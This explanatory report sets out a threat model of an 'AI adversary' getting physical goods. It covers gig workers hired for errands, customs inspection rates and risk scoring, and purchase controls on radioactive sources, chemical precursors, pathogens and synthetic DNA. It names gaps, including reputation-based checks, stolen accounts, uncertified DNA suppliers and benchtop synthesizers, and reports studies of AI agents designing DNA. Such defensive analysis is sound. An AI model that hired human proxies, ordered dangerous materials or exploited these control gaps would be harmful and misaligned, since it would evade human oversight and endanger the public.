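Russian services have used hired strangers for sabotage, and these helpers have tended to last a much shorter time. On 20 March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Prosecutors at the Old Bailey showed that Dylan Earl, a young drug dealer from Leicestershire, had taken on the job over Telegram from contacts in the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Earl then recruited the men who started the fire, and one of them filmed it on a phone.

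Police arrested Earl about three weeks later. His messages revealed further plans, including one to kidnap a Russian businessman in London. In October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years.

Chapman and Earl were both careless about evidence, so skill explains little of the difference in how long their operations lasted. A warehouse fire brings firefighters and detectives within the hour and gives them every reason to go through camera footage and phone records, while a laptop delivered by courier gives nobody a reason to look. If all of a plan's physical steps resemble Chapman's, surveillance systems may hold the records for years before anyone asks for them.

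In both cases, however, the helpers went to prison, and the people who had given the orders stayed out of reach. Of the 14 defendants in the October 2026 laptop case, the two Americans were in custody, and ten of the others were in China.

### Harder fieldwork and cheaper helpers

Mulligan expects AI to make a spy's work on the street much harder. Security services have long collected more footage than they could watch, and software can now search it. He describes systems that could notice when a suspected officer passes close to a stranger, identify the stranger by face and start following him too. Because the recordings last, a service could also go back and find the agent who visited a hiding place a week after the officer did. Mulligan thinks software can also detect small errors that could expose an officer, such as setting a paper cup down too carefully for someone dropping litter,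 so that the memory card inside doesn't fall out. Much of this is a forecast, as he makes few claims about what services do today.

If trained officers will struggle, an amateur hired through an errand site will probably do worse. She hasn't been trained to notice when someone is following her, and she may well film herself doing the job because the customer has asked for proof.

But the surveillance Mulligan describes starts from a suspect and works outwards to the people he meets. A stranger hired this morning for one errand is on no watchlist and will never meet her employer. Mulligan concludes that cover will matter more as surveillance improves, and that spy services will need more officers without official posts. A gig worker has better cover than any of those officers because she really is an ordinary person running an errand and can answer questions truthfully.

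A helper hired for $25 is also cheap to replace. An AI that loses her loses $25 and perhaps an account, while a spy service that loses an agent loses years of work and may face a diplomatic row. Long prison sentences may frighten off people who know what they are joining, but they can't deter someone who thinks she is checking a shop's opening hours. Some people also still help knowingly. According to Help Net Security, the FBI says North Korea's IT workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, sit through job interviews and ship packages, and that they "strategically target those under financial stress". Researchers expect the effect of the Texas raids to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

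One reason may be that each home now holds fewer devices. The Texas case involved about 187 devices in more than 40 homes, an average of fewer than five per home, while agents took more than 90 laptops from Chapman's house alone. If the Texas homes are typical, losing any one of them does North Korea very little harm.

Some helpers, however, are hard to replace. Errands are cheap because almost anyone can do them and the customer loses little if one goes wrong. A step that takes skill, several months or access to a guarded building needs a particular kind of person, and few such people take $25 jobs. Chapman received valuable equipment, handled identity forms and kept other people's jobs running for years. Finding someone like her takes time, and each attempt means approaching strangers who may refuse or go to the police. Arrests therefore do much more damage to plans that rely on a few trusted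 people than to plans made up of small errands.

An arrest can also lead investigators back to the platform. The worker's phone shows which account posted the job, and the platform can see everything else that account has posted, which no individual worker can. Mehta and Deshkumar want platforms to act earlier, by limiting how fast an account can post, requiring a person to approve risky jobs and telling workers when a job came from software. Mulligan suggests in a footnote that a security service's AI could use the same kind of labour, paying people nearby a small fee to inspect a suspicious piece of litter or take a photograph.

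Account numbers would help the platform link jobs more than names would. The busiest programmatic account in the February study posted 20 jobs under three names, and a worker who saw its advertisements might have thought they came from three customers. But all 20 jobs carried the same account number, so anyone with access to the site's records could have connected them.

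## Goods in transit: customs, post and carriers

Suppose an AI agent that does the purchasing for a small engineering firm in Ghent orders a €40 circuit board from a seller in Shenzhen, though nobody at the firm wanted one. Similar software at a distributor in California orders a sea container of machine parts from a factory near Shanghai. Both orders are digital and look like any other, but the goods have to travel thousands of miles, and at each stage somebody handles them and keeps a record.

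### The parcel to Ghent

The seller ships the board through an account with a marketplace or a carrier. The account identifies him and shows how he pays, and the label shows the firm's name and address. A tracking number links the account to the label, and every depot that scans it records the time and place. So far only the businesses handling the parcel can see this information.

Goods entering the EU need an entry summary declaration, which customs authorities use to assess risk before the goods arrive. The European Commission's *Customs Controls* calls the declaration the "first line of defence for customs authorities". An import declaration then states what the board is and what it is worth. Since 1 November 2026, low-value parcels have also needed a product identifier so that authorities can trace goods that break the rules, according to Legal 500's *EU Adds A €2 Handling Fee To Its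 New Duty* (2026). About 95% of EU import declarations clear within an hour, according to the European Commission's *Customs*.

An officer may hold the parcel because its data match a risk profile, because the declared value looks too low, or because his office is running a campaign on electronics. Otherwise it goes through unopened. In 2025, EU customs authorities carried out 387,588 checks on whether products met EU rules, or one for every 15,385 items, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs*. In 2022 it was one in 4,926. Officers made more checks in 2025, but imports had roughly quadrupled. These figures leave out searches for drugs and other contraband, so the share of parcels that officers open must be somewhat higher.

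Finally, a courier who perhaps visits the firm twice a week hands over the box and records the time. He sees a reception desk and someone he knows.

### The container to California

The shipping line issues a bill of lading, which is its receipt for the cargo, and the ship's manifest lists all the bills of lading on board. Imports worth more than $2,500 generally also need a formal entry, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Merchandise* (2026). The entry establishes the value and tariff class of the goods. Many importers hire a licensed broker to file the entry, so one more person reads the paperwork.

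Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can then put the container through a large X-ray or gamma-ray scanner. An official told Congress that officers had scanned more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal year 2025, according to Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026). The share scanned varies widely by kind of transport. The table shows the American shares for fiscal 2024, from the Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows*, alongside the EU's product checks for 2025.

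| What crosses the border | Kind of check | Share checked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail cars entering the US | Scan | about 98% | Congressional Research Service |
| Commercial trucks entering the US | Scan | 15% | Congressional Research Service |
| Sea containers entering the US | Scan | 2% | Congressional Research Service |
| Passenger vehicles entering the US | Scan | 1% | Congressional Research Service |
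| Items imported into the EU | Product check | 0.0065% | Il Sole 24 Ore |

If officers have no particular reason to pick the container, it therefore has about a one in fifty chance of being scanned. A scan only produces an image, and someone has to notice something odd in it before officers open the doors. Accurately declared machine parts will match their description in the image.

The number of containers that officers go on to open is hard to establish. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found in January 2026 that CBP had not clearly defined or reported its results for inspection rates or for container and cargo examinations. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security has also criticised CBP for not making full use of its large scanners, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*.

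The distributor's reputation can also affect how closely customs checks a container. CBP runs a voluntary scheme, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, in which it reviews companies' supply-chain security and may give members less scrutiny or faster processing in return. Members accounted for more than 51% of US imports by value in fiscal 2023, according to GAO. If the distributor is a member, its container may well go straight onto a truck, and the warehouse staff who unload it could be the first people to see the contents since the factory closed it.

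### A record of almost everything

Customs authorities hold data on nearly every declared shipment but physically inspect only a small share. People often confuse the two. A statement such as "customs screens every parcel" can be true of the data even though officers open almost none of the parcels.

The person who declares goods to customs may gain from misstating what they are or what they are worth. The Commission warns in *Ensuring fairness and safety* (2026) that many low-value parcels are undervalued or falsely declared. Inspections can catch what the data miss because an officer compares the goods with the declaration, but they take up the officer's time.

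The data on a shipment can also be very sparse. Until 2025, most shipments worth $800 or less could enter the United States duty-free under the de minimis exemption. U.S. Customs and Border Protection processed more than 1.36 billion of them in fiscal 2024, almost ten times as many as in 2015. Many needed only a manifest or bill of lading to enter. The agency concedes that these documents often did not identify who was causing the goods to cross the border, who would finally receive them, or even what was in the package.

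Parcels sent by post left even less paperwork. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's (CBP) *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026), the US Postal Service sorted incoming international mail at its own centres before passing it to CBP, and nobody prepared a customs entry for parcels under the de minimis exemption. For some of these parcels, an investigator would have learned little more from the paperwork than that a package had arrived.

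Good sales and delivery records, like number-plate reads, are most useful once police have a reason to check them. If police found the circuit board inside something dangerous, they could ask the seller and the carrier where it went and would probably reach the Ghent firm quickly.

### What a risk score picks up

Risk scoring rates each shipment from its data so that officers can focus on those most likely to break the rules. Authorities don't publish the exact scoring method, but the main factors are known. A sender or recipient with past violations raises the score, and a company with no trading history may too. A long detour through a third country also warrants scrutiny, as does a description that doesn't fit the weight, price or claimed origin. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), for example, reports that CBP was increasingly stopping low-value shipments with a misrepresented certificate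 of origin.

Most of these clues arise from a human smuggler's problems. He may have a criminal record, and he wants to hide the goods or avoid the duty, so something in his paperwork has to be false. The AI in Ghent doesn't have these problems. The firm has bought electronics for years, the parcel takes the usual route, and the firm describes the goods accurately and pays the duty. A well-designed system should give this parcel a low score, because everything in the declaration is true. The trouble is the AI's purpose for the board, and importers don't have to state a purpose on an ordinary declaration.

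If a firm that has only ever bought circuit boards starts importing laboratory incubators, software that compares each shipment with the firm's past ones could still flag the change. This is weak evidence, since firms often take on new work. A company registered last month might also get a closer look because it has no history, but so might any honest start-up.

The goods are a much better clue than the trader's reputation, because they are the same whoever ordered them. Scans and licence requirements therefore keep most of their value against an AI adversary, but controls based on reputation become considerably less useful.

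Staff at the receiving firm may notice more than customs can. A receptionist who signs for a box that nobody remembers ordering can ask about it, and a bookkeeper sees the invoice. Whether they act depends on how much they trust the purchasing software.

Customs policy is starting to rely more on companies' reputations. Insider.gr's *Η Κομισιόν χαιρετίζει την ιστορική συμφωνία για τη μεταρρύθμιση της τελωνειακής ένωσης* reports that, under the EU reform negotiators agreed in March 2026, companies with strong compliance records will get simpler procedures and fewer checks. This makes sense against human smugglers, and it frees officers for riskier shipments. But an AI adversary working through one of these companies would also face fewer checks, because of the record its staff had built.

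Even now, that reputation is an imperfect guide. About 4% of the members of CTPAT, the American scheme, were involved in at least one security incident between fiscal 2020 and 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CTPAT Enforcement Needs Improvement, Report Finds*, which summarises a GAO audit. Drugs accounted for 49% of the cases. GAO also found missing and duplicated entries in CBP's incident data, so the true share could be higher or lower.

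### The end of the duty-free parcel

The United States ended the duty exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong in May 2025 and for nearly everyone else on 29 August. Baertlein (2025) reports in *CBP has processed nearly 24 million parcels that would have been duty-free* that postal traffic to the country was down 81% that day. Over the following seven and a half weeks, CBP processed nearly 24 million packages that would once have qualified for the exemption. That is about 450,000 a day, compared with 3.7 million a day in fiscal 2024. The comparison is rough because the newer count may leave out Chinese parcels, which had already lost the exemption.

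Over a longer period, Supply Chain Dive reports that the government had collected duty on 246 million low-value shipments in 2025, as of mid-December. Yet CBP writes in its June 2026 rule suspending the exemption indefinitely that there has been "no reduction in the overwhelming volume" of such shipments. This is hard to reconcile with the other numbers, unless CBP means the years before the exemption ended.

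Importers of cheap goods now have to give more information. Under the new postal procedure, only the owner, the purchaser or a licensed broker may file, and foreign postal operators no longer can. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the filer sends CBP a monthly spreadsheet with each parcel's tracking number, description, tariff class, origin and value. It is due on the seventh of the month after the goods arrive. By then most parcels will have reached their recipients, so the spreadsheet is more useful for collecting duty and tracing goods later than for stopping them.

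In the EU, the €3 duty that began in July 2026 cut volumes of low-value shipments by more than 60% on average in the third quarter, according to ANSA's *Commissione Ue, con nuovi dazi già crollati di oltre il 60%* (2026). A Commission official said it was too early to tell how much of this trade had disappeared and how much had switched to bulk freight. Since November, sellers have also had to pay a €2 handling fee for each type of item in a parcel, according to The Straits Times' *EU’s new levy on parcels kicks in*.

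Dutch customs officers see more companies importing goods in bulk, storing them inside the EU and selling to consumers from there, and think at least some of the trade has switched to this model, according to Mixnews' *Дешёвых посылок из Китая в ЕС стало почти вдвое меньше* (2026). Legal 500 reports that the shopping platform Shein has been investing in warehouse space. The Commission wants to extend both charges to goods held in customs warehouses, which might slow this shift.

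The switch to bulk shipments makes inspection far easier, because customs can check one container of circuit boards instead of thousands of separate parcels. But the declaration then names the warehouse company as the importer. If the Ghent firm orders the same board from a warehouse in Poland, customs never learns that the firm exists.

### Goods that cross no customs border

A parcel from Warsaw to Ghent crosses national borders but stays inside the EU's customs union, so customs treats it much like a parcel sent from Ohio to Texas. Nobody files a declaration or advance data, so customs has no information from which to calculate a risk score. The parcel also misses the large scanners, which are at ports and external border crossings.

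The seller and the carrier keep records, as they do for any online order. Carriers also restrict dangerous goods, and a worker sorting packages may notice one that leaks or smells.

American postal inspectors generally need a warrant to open a sealed domestic parcel, whereas customs officers can open a parcel from abroad without one. To get a warrant, inspectors need grounds for suspicion, which have to come from somewhere else, such as a tip or an existing investigation.

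An AI adversary that could buy everything it needed within one large economy would never have to move goods through customs. Sellers of some goods would still have to check its licence. Other goods would still have to be physically delivered, and those deliveries would be well recorded but almost never inspected.

### Why seizures are not a detection rate

When European officers do check a product, they often find something wrong. Of the consignments they checked in 2025, they suspended the release of more than half (205,888) and refused about 15% (58,391). In a European Commission campaign covering 20,000 toys and small electronic goods, more than half broke EU product standards, and 84% of those tested in a laboratory were dangerous, according to the Commission's *Large-scale EU customs control action* (2026).

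Across all imports, however, customs refused only 9.7 items per million in 2025. This figure is the share of all imported items that were refused, although Il Sole 24 Ore calls it the detection rate. A detection rate would be the share of rule-breaking items that officers caught, and nobody knows how many such items arrived. If 1% of the EU's nearly six billion imported items broke the rules, officers stopped about one in a thousand of them. If 10% did, they stopped about one in ten thousand. Only a random sample of all imports could show the true percentage, because officers in the campaign chose goods they already suspected.

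Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. CBP's trade seizures rose from 48,444 in fiscal 2024 to 57,360 in fiscal 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Customs Enforcement Statistics*. MLex's *US Customs claims $1 billion in new revenues since de minimis termination* (2025) reports that, according to a CBP announcement in December 2025, seizures of illegal goods that would once have qualified for the de minimis exemption were up 82%. These increases may mean that officers caught a larger share of illegal goods, that more illegal goods arrived, or that stricter paperwork requirements created more offences to find.

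Seizure figures also depend on the unit counted. The White House attributes 98% of narcotics seizures in fiscal 2024 to low-value shipments, but this is a share of cases, so an envelope of pills counts the same as a container with a tonne of cocaine. In the EU, the best-performing member state had a discovery rate 384 times that of the worst, according to The Brussels Times' *Surging imports overwhelm EU customs as safety checks hit record low*. Differences in the goods can hardly explain a gap that large, so much of it probably reflects how thoroughly officers search and how they count.

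All these statistics concern goods that broke a rule. An officer who opened the parcel for Ghent would find a circuit board that matched its description and send it on.

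## Buying laboratory materials and controlled substances

An electronics seller has no duty to ask what a circuit board is for, but for more dangerous goods, governments require the buyer to get permission first or the seller to identify the buyer. These controls apply before the goods ship, so they don't rely on a customs officer inspecting the right parcel.

Officials list the materials they want to control, often with a minimum quantity or concentration, and everything else stays on open sale. Buyers of listed materials need a licence or registration, for which they may have to show that they have a suitable building and trained staff. When an order arrives, the seller runs a know-your-customer check to establish who the buyer is and whether the purchase makes sense for them. The seller keeps a record of the sale, usually for some years, and reports suspicious orders to the police or a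 regulator. Inspectors may later visit the buyer and compare the stock with the records.

Suppose an AI adversary gets into a hospital's purchasing system and orders a replacement for the radioactive source in one of the hospital's machines. The hospital has a licence, and the seller has supplied it for ten years. The seller checks the order and finds nothing wrong because everything on the form is true. But the source goes to the hospital, where staff sign for it and lock it up, and an inspector may ask to see it. The adversary would still need someone to carry it out of a guarded room.

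### Radioactive sources, chemicals and pathogens

Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources to treat cancer, examine welds and measure the contents of tanks. The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks sources in five categories by the harm they could do. Its code of conduct on their security is voluntary, but national laws require much of what it recommends. In the United States, anyone can buy a smoke detector containing a tiny amount of radioactive material, but owners of dangerous sources need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or their state. For the top two categories, federal rules also require background checks on staff who can reach the source unescorted, and the seller must confirm the buyer's licence before shipping. Both parties must report the transfer to a national tracking system by the end of the next business day. EU law also requires a licence for high-activity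 sealed sources.

Chemical precursors are harder to control. They can be used to make explosives, illegal drugs or toxic weapons, but many also have ordinary uses in farming and industry. The EU's regulation on explosives precursors bars sales of the most worrying ones to the public above set concentrations, except where a member state issues licences. Business buyers must state their trade and the intended use, and sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. In Great Britain, members of the public need a Home Office licence to buy such chemicals. In the United States, federal purchase rules are stricter for drug precursors. Companies that handle the main ones must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration and report unusual orders.

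Until July 2023, the United States also had a security programme for sites that stored dangerous chemicals, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. High-risk plants and warehouses had to adopt a security plan, check staff against a terrorist watchlist and admit federal inspectors. Congress then let the programme's legal authority expire. The agency that ran it still offers advice and visits, but companies may decline them. The purchase rules remain in place, but the lapse weakened checks on chemicals after delivery, when the hospital in the example had its best chance of noticing something.

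American law is much stricter for listed pathogens. A laboratory must join the register that Batalis describes, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. Federal officials inspect the laboratory and must approve a transfer in advance. British law requires anyone holding a listed pathogen to notify the Home Office, and police can ask who has access to it.

A registration system covers only the people who register. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* mentions an illegal laboratory in California that held infectious agents and laboratory mice without any biosafety oversight or the required licences, which its owners had not applied for. The rules made no difference until someone came across the building. Pathogens also occur in nature, so getting them doesn't always require a purchase.

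The table sets these three regimes beside synthetic DNA, which has the newest rules and the least settled ones.

| Material | What the law requires in late 2026 | What is voluntary or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive sources | Licences; for the most dangerous, staff checks and tracked transfers | The international code of conduct; many weak sources are exempt |
| Chemical precursors | EU and British limits on public sales; US registration for the main drug precursors | Measures that the lapsed US site programme used to require |
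| Listed pathogens | US registration, FBI checks, approved transfers and inspections | Organisms that are not on the list |
| Synthetic DNA | Buyers with US federal research money must use certified suppliers, in stages until October 2027 | Screening of most other orders |

### How companies screen DNA orders

Synthetic DNA is DNA that a company or a machine builds to a customer's design. A biologist uploads a sequence, which is the order of the DNA's chemical letters, and the finished material arrives by post. Companies that screen orders compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and they also look into the customer. Gammack, an executive of a DNA company, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that after a match, the provider investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

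Screening of synthetic DNA orders began with the companies that sell the DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that scientists first built a virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and that private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s. Many large providers later joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both orders and customers. Gammack calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system", because nobody can make a company join.

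The US health department recommends that providers verify who will receive worrying sequences and keep records of the transfer, according to ASPR, its preparedness agency. In April 2024, the White House required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy from providers that screened, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Providers only had to declare that they screened. In May 2025, a presidential order told officials to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the order's deadline by 15 months.

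### The American policy of November 2026

The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, describes its main terms. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers by posing as a dishonest buyer, whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers' own assurances.

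Penalties fall mostly on the buyer. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole university. University administrators therefore have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories order, which helps when an order comes from software that nobody is supervising closely.

The reporting rules may matter as much as the penalties. Verified screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so reporting will no longer depend entirely on the company that could lose the sale.

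But the policy covers only people who take federal research money. A privately funded laboratory, a company or a hobbyist can buy from an uncertified supplier. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may well screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to. A supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later president can also revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on whether it gets the funds.

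Scientists interviewed by *Science* mostly favoured the new US rules on synthetic DNA, with reservations, according to an article in a Chinese science newspaper (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder and hopes it will push companies to screen all their customers. Drew Endy of Stanford worries that NIST has a lot to do in little time and may not get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation, because screening is one measure among many.

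Congress could close the gap for private buyers. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a similar bill, and California is considering its own. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to act. DNA companies have also asked for a law, because those that screen lose sales to those that don't. With this much support the federal bills may pass, but neither had as of 12 November, according to NTI.

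### Rules outside the United States

European rules were less advanced in 2026. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, noted in January that the European Commission had put screening into its biotechnology bill. The bill cannot bind any company until the European Parliament and the member states agree to it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a June essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that Britain had named mandatory screening as a priority and New Zealand had introduced legislation. These accounts suggest that British and German providers were still screening voluntarily in the summer of 2026.

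American funding rules already influence some DNA providers abroad. The IFP essay mentions a German provider that started using a premium screening tool because its customers needed screened DNA to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins (2026) thinks access to the American market may spread screening around the world faster than diplomacy would (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). This seems plausible for companies that want American university customers, but much less plausible for those that sell only in their own country.

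### Why IFP picks DNA

The essay calls synthetic DNA "the highest-leverage chokepoint in the biological threat chain". Staff at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on screening, wrote it, so they have a stake in the answer. But they and their research partners also spent several months assessing more than 200 other points where a defender could intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets.

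Part of their argument is that nearly every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA at an early step. By contrast, restrictions on a particular laboratory animal would stop only someone who needed that animal, and people can make a standard growth medium from kitchen ingredients. If the argument is right, a DNA order comes close to being an unavoidable touchpoint.

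A seller can learn almost nothing about a buyer's plans from an order for pipettes, because every biologist uses them. A DNA order contains the sequence itself, which software can compare with known dangerous sequences in seconds. This comparison is the most useful feature against an AI adversary, because the result is the same whether the order came from a professor, a student or a program using the professor's account.

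IFP counts about 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, with 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Laws in those three places would therefore reach more than two-thirds of the providers. A buyer can't easily make gene-length DNA at home, because high-quality production takes difficult chemistry and careful checking.

The cost of screening customers looks manageable. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. IFP also cites British estimates that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, mainly by preventing pandemics. That figure depends on a guess about how often pandemics would otherwise occur, and there is little data on deliberate ones. IFP's essay says no one is known to have used synthetic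 DNA to build a biological weapon.

### How much screening is enough

IFP wants more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If both targets were just met and buyers chose providers at random, 20% of dangerous orders would go to companies that don't screen. Screening would miss a tenth of the rest, so 28% of dangerous orders would go through in total.

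That is a large improvement on no screening, but refusing orders clearly isn't enough on its own. IFP agrees, and relies on deterrence and monitoring for much of the benefit. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police find stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars did. Similarly, someone who can't tell which companies screen may decide not to risk an order.

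The comparison with car theft is less reassuring than it looks, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, while a person with a single dangerous plan may need only a few deliveries. In IFP's own model, which follows an attacker through repeated attempts, raising coverage from 10% to 20% changes very little, and the benefit grows quickly only above 50 or 60%. For a single random order, each extra point of coverage would help equally, so the faster gains at high coverage must come from the rest of the model, in which attackers give up or police catch them after a failed attempt.

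An AI adversary does not fear prison, so the threat of prosecution may not deter it. A supplier's report of a refused order can also lead police to an innocent person whose account the adversary used. The report would still be useful, because the account holder could tell them that she never placed the order. Such a denial might sound like an excuse if investigators assumed a human attacker, but if they were considering an AI adversary, they would have reason to check the login records before dismissing it.

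### Uneven screening and other ways round the chokepoint

Independent tests have found that current screening misses some orders it should stop, and AI-designed sequences may make this worse. Stewart adds in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that typical screening flags many harmless orders, which people then have to review at some expense. A company under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to review fewer of them.

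A more basic objection is that some routes may not require ordering DNA. Gronvall points out that scientists have many ways of altering DNA without building it from scratch. The IFP essay describes live pathogens as a comparably important chokepoint, which is in some tension with calling DNA the highest-leverage one. Perhaps DNA screening covers a large share of the routes at low cost. That's a good reason to have it, but it doesn't mean an adversary has to order DNA.

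Five months after the essay, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian had become more cautious. Their update for Sentinel Bio, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), concludes that technical advances have made screening gene-length orders insufficient on its own. They are working on screening for shorter pieces and on better software, and they say they would give synthesis screening, their main project, a lower priority if it stopped being robust enough.

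### Machines that make DNA on the bench

A benchtop synthesizer lets a customer make DNA in their own laboratory. After buying the machine once, the customer can make many different sequences without ordering each one from a company. NTI's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, published in 2023, warned that such machines could break up the centralised market on which screening relies. Surveillance could detect the sale and delivery of the machine, but there would be no later DNA orders or parcels to detect. The owner would still need supplies, but their delivery doesn't show which sequence the owner will make.

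Under the November policy, a new device that federally funded researchers buy must itself block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, and it may work offline only under conditions that NIST has approved. This control relies on software, so its strength against an AI adversary depends more on computer security than on cameras or couriers. Gronvall objects that the rule covers only new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but doesn't require them to.

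IFP considers today's benchtop machines few in number and limited in ability, and argues that building in controls now will be far easier than refitting thousands of devices later. But in June IFP knew of nobody working full-time on securing these machines, and in November Monrad and colleagues still knew of nobody doing so.

### Checks that don't reach the purpose

A vaccine researcher and an attacker may want the same piece of DNA. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) observe that a DNA provider can't easily tell whether a sequence was designed for safe or harmful aims. They propose that design software keep a tamper-evident log of how each sequence was designed, which the customer could submit with the order. In their view, the technical parts already exist, but the system still needs an organisation to run it and enough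 people to read the logs. An adversary that knew someone would read the log could presumably choose design steps that looked innocent.

Every purchase control covers materials with legitimate uses, such as radioactive sources, solvents and listed pathogens, so regulators judge the buyer. This works well as long as the buyer's own staff decide what to order. If an AI system places the orders and staff approve them in batches, the licence still describes the institution correctly, but the seller can learn very little from it about why a particular order was placed.

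Some proposed improvements would make reputation even more important. IFP wants a shared credential that would let a researcher prove her legitimacy once and order from any provider. This would save everyone time and could reveal odd patterns across companies that no single seller would see, but it would also make a stolen login considerably more valuable.

In announcing a report on AI and biological weapons, the American research organisation RAND (2026) argues that cutting off access to materials may stop a lone person with few resources, but that a well-funded group can work around such barriers. To counter such groups, it wants systems that connect events which look harmless separately. An AI adversary might resemble the lone person or the group, depending on how much money and help it could get. But the FBI, or anyone else running such a system, can combine only what companies have recorded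 and passed on, and companies file no suspicious-order reports on the ordinary supplies that make up most of a laboratory's purchases.

### From a design to a working sample

If an AI adversary could turn a design into material without human skill, the purchase of laboratory materials would be almost the last chance to stop it. In *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), RAND tested part of this ability by asking eight AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to design DNA pieces, operate a benchtop synthesizer and write laboratory instructions. The models worked as agents, able to take a series of actions on their own, but the synthesizer's controls were simulated. One target was a harmless protein that glows green, and the other came from a virus.

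All eight models produced biologically coherent DNA in at least some attempts. But according to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), an account of the study by a University of Virginia scholar, the models released before GPT-5 consistently made a small error that would have prevented the pieces from fitting together. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably avoided it, and their designs passed every scoring test, including expert review.

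The researchers also tested one design in a real laboratory. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 had designed DNA for the green protein, and people made the DNA, assembled it and put it into bacteria, which glowed green under ultraviolet light. The agent's instructions needed only minor changes, but the people doing the lab work were skilled and knew which changes to make.

Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused every request for help with the virus, and o3 and Opus 4 also refused about half the requests for the harmless protein. The researchers warn against treating these refusals as effective protection, since they made no serious attempt to overcome them. Refusals are also designed for cases where a person asks an AI for help, so they give little reassurance about an AI that has adopted the aim itself.

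The study covered one method of assembly, and the researchers had chosen some of the materials in advance. It couldn't measure what people and agents might do together. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a related RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), found that seven agents could begin to use specialist biology software. Both studies mostly concern digital tasks rather than physical ones.

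### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Each participant had 156 hours in a laboratory, split into 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

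Participants received five goals but no training in the techniques. They had to work out for themselves how to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The three middle tasks formed the core sequence, which models the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

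Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily arise by chance. Most participants in both groups got stuck, despite having a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts.

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's own summary of the trial, gives 16 of 17 steps. IFP repeats those numbers but calls the steps tasks, of which there were only five. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4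 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

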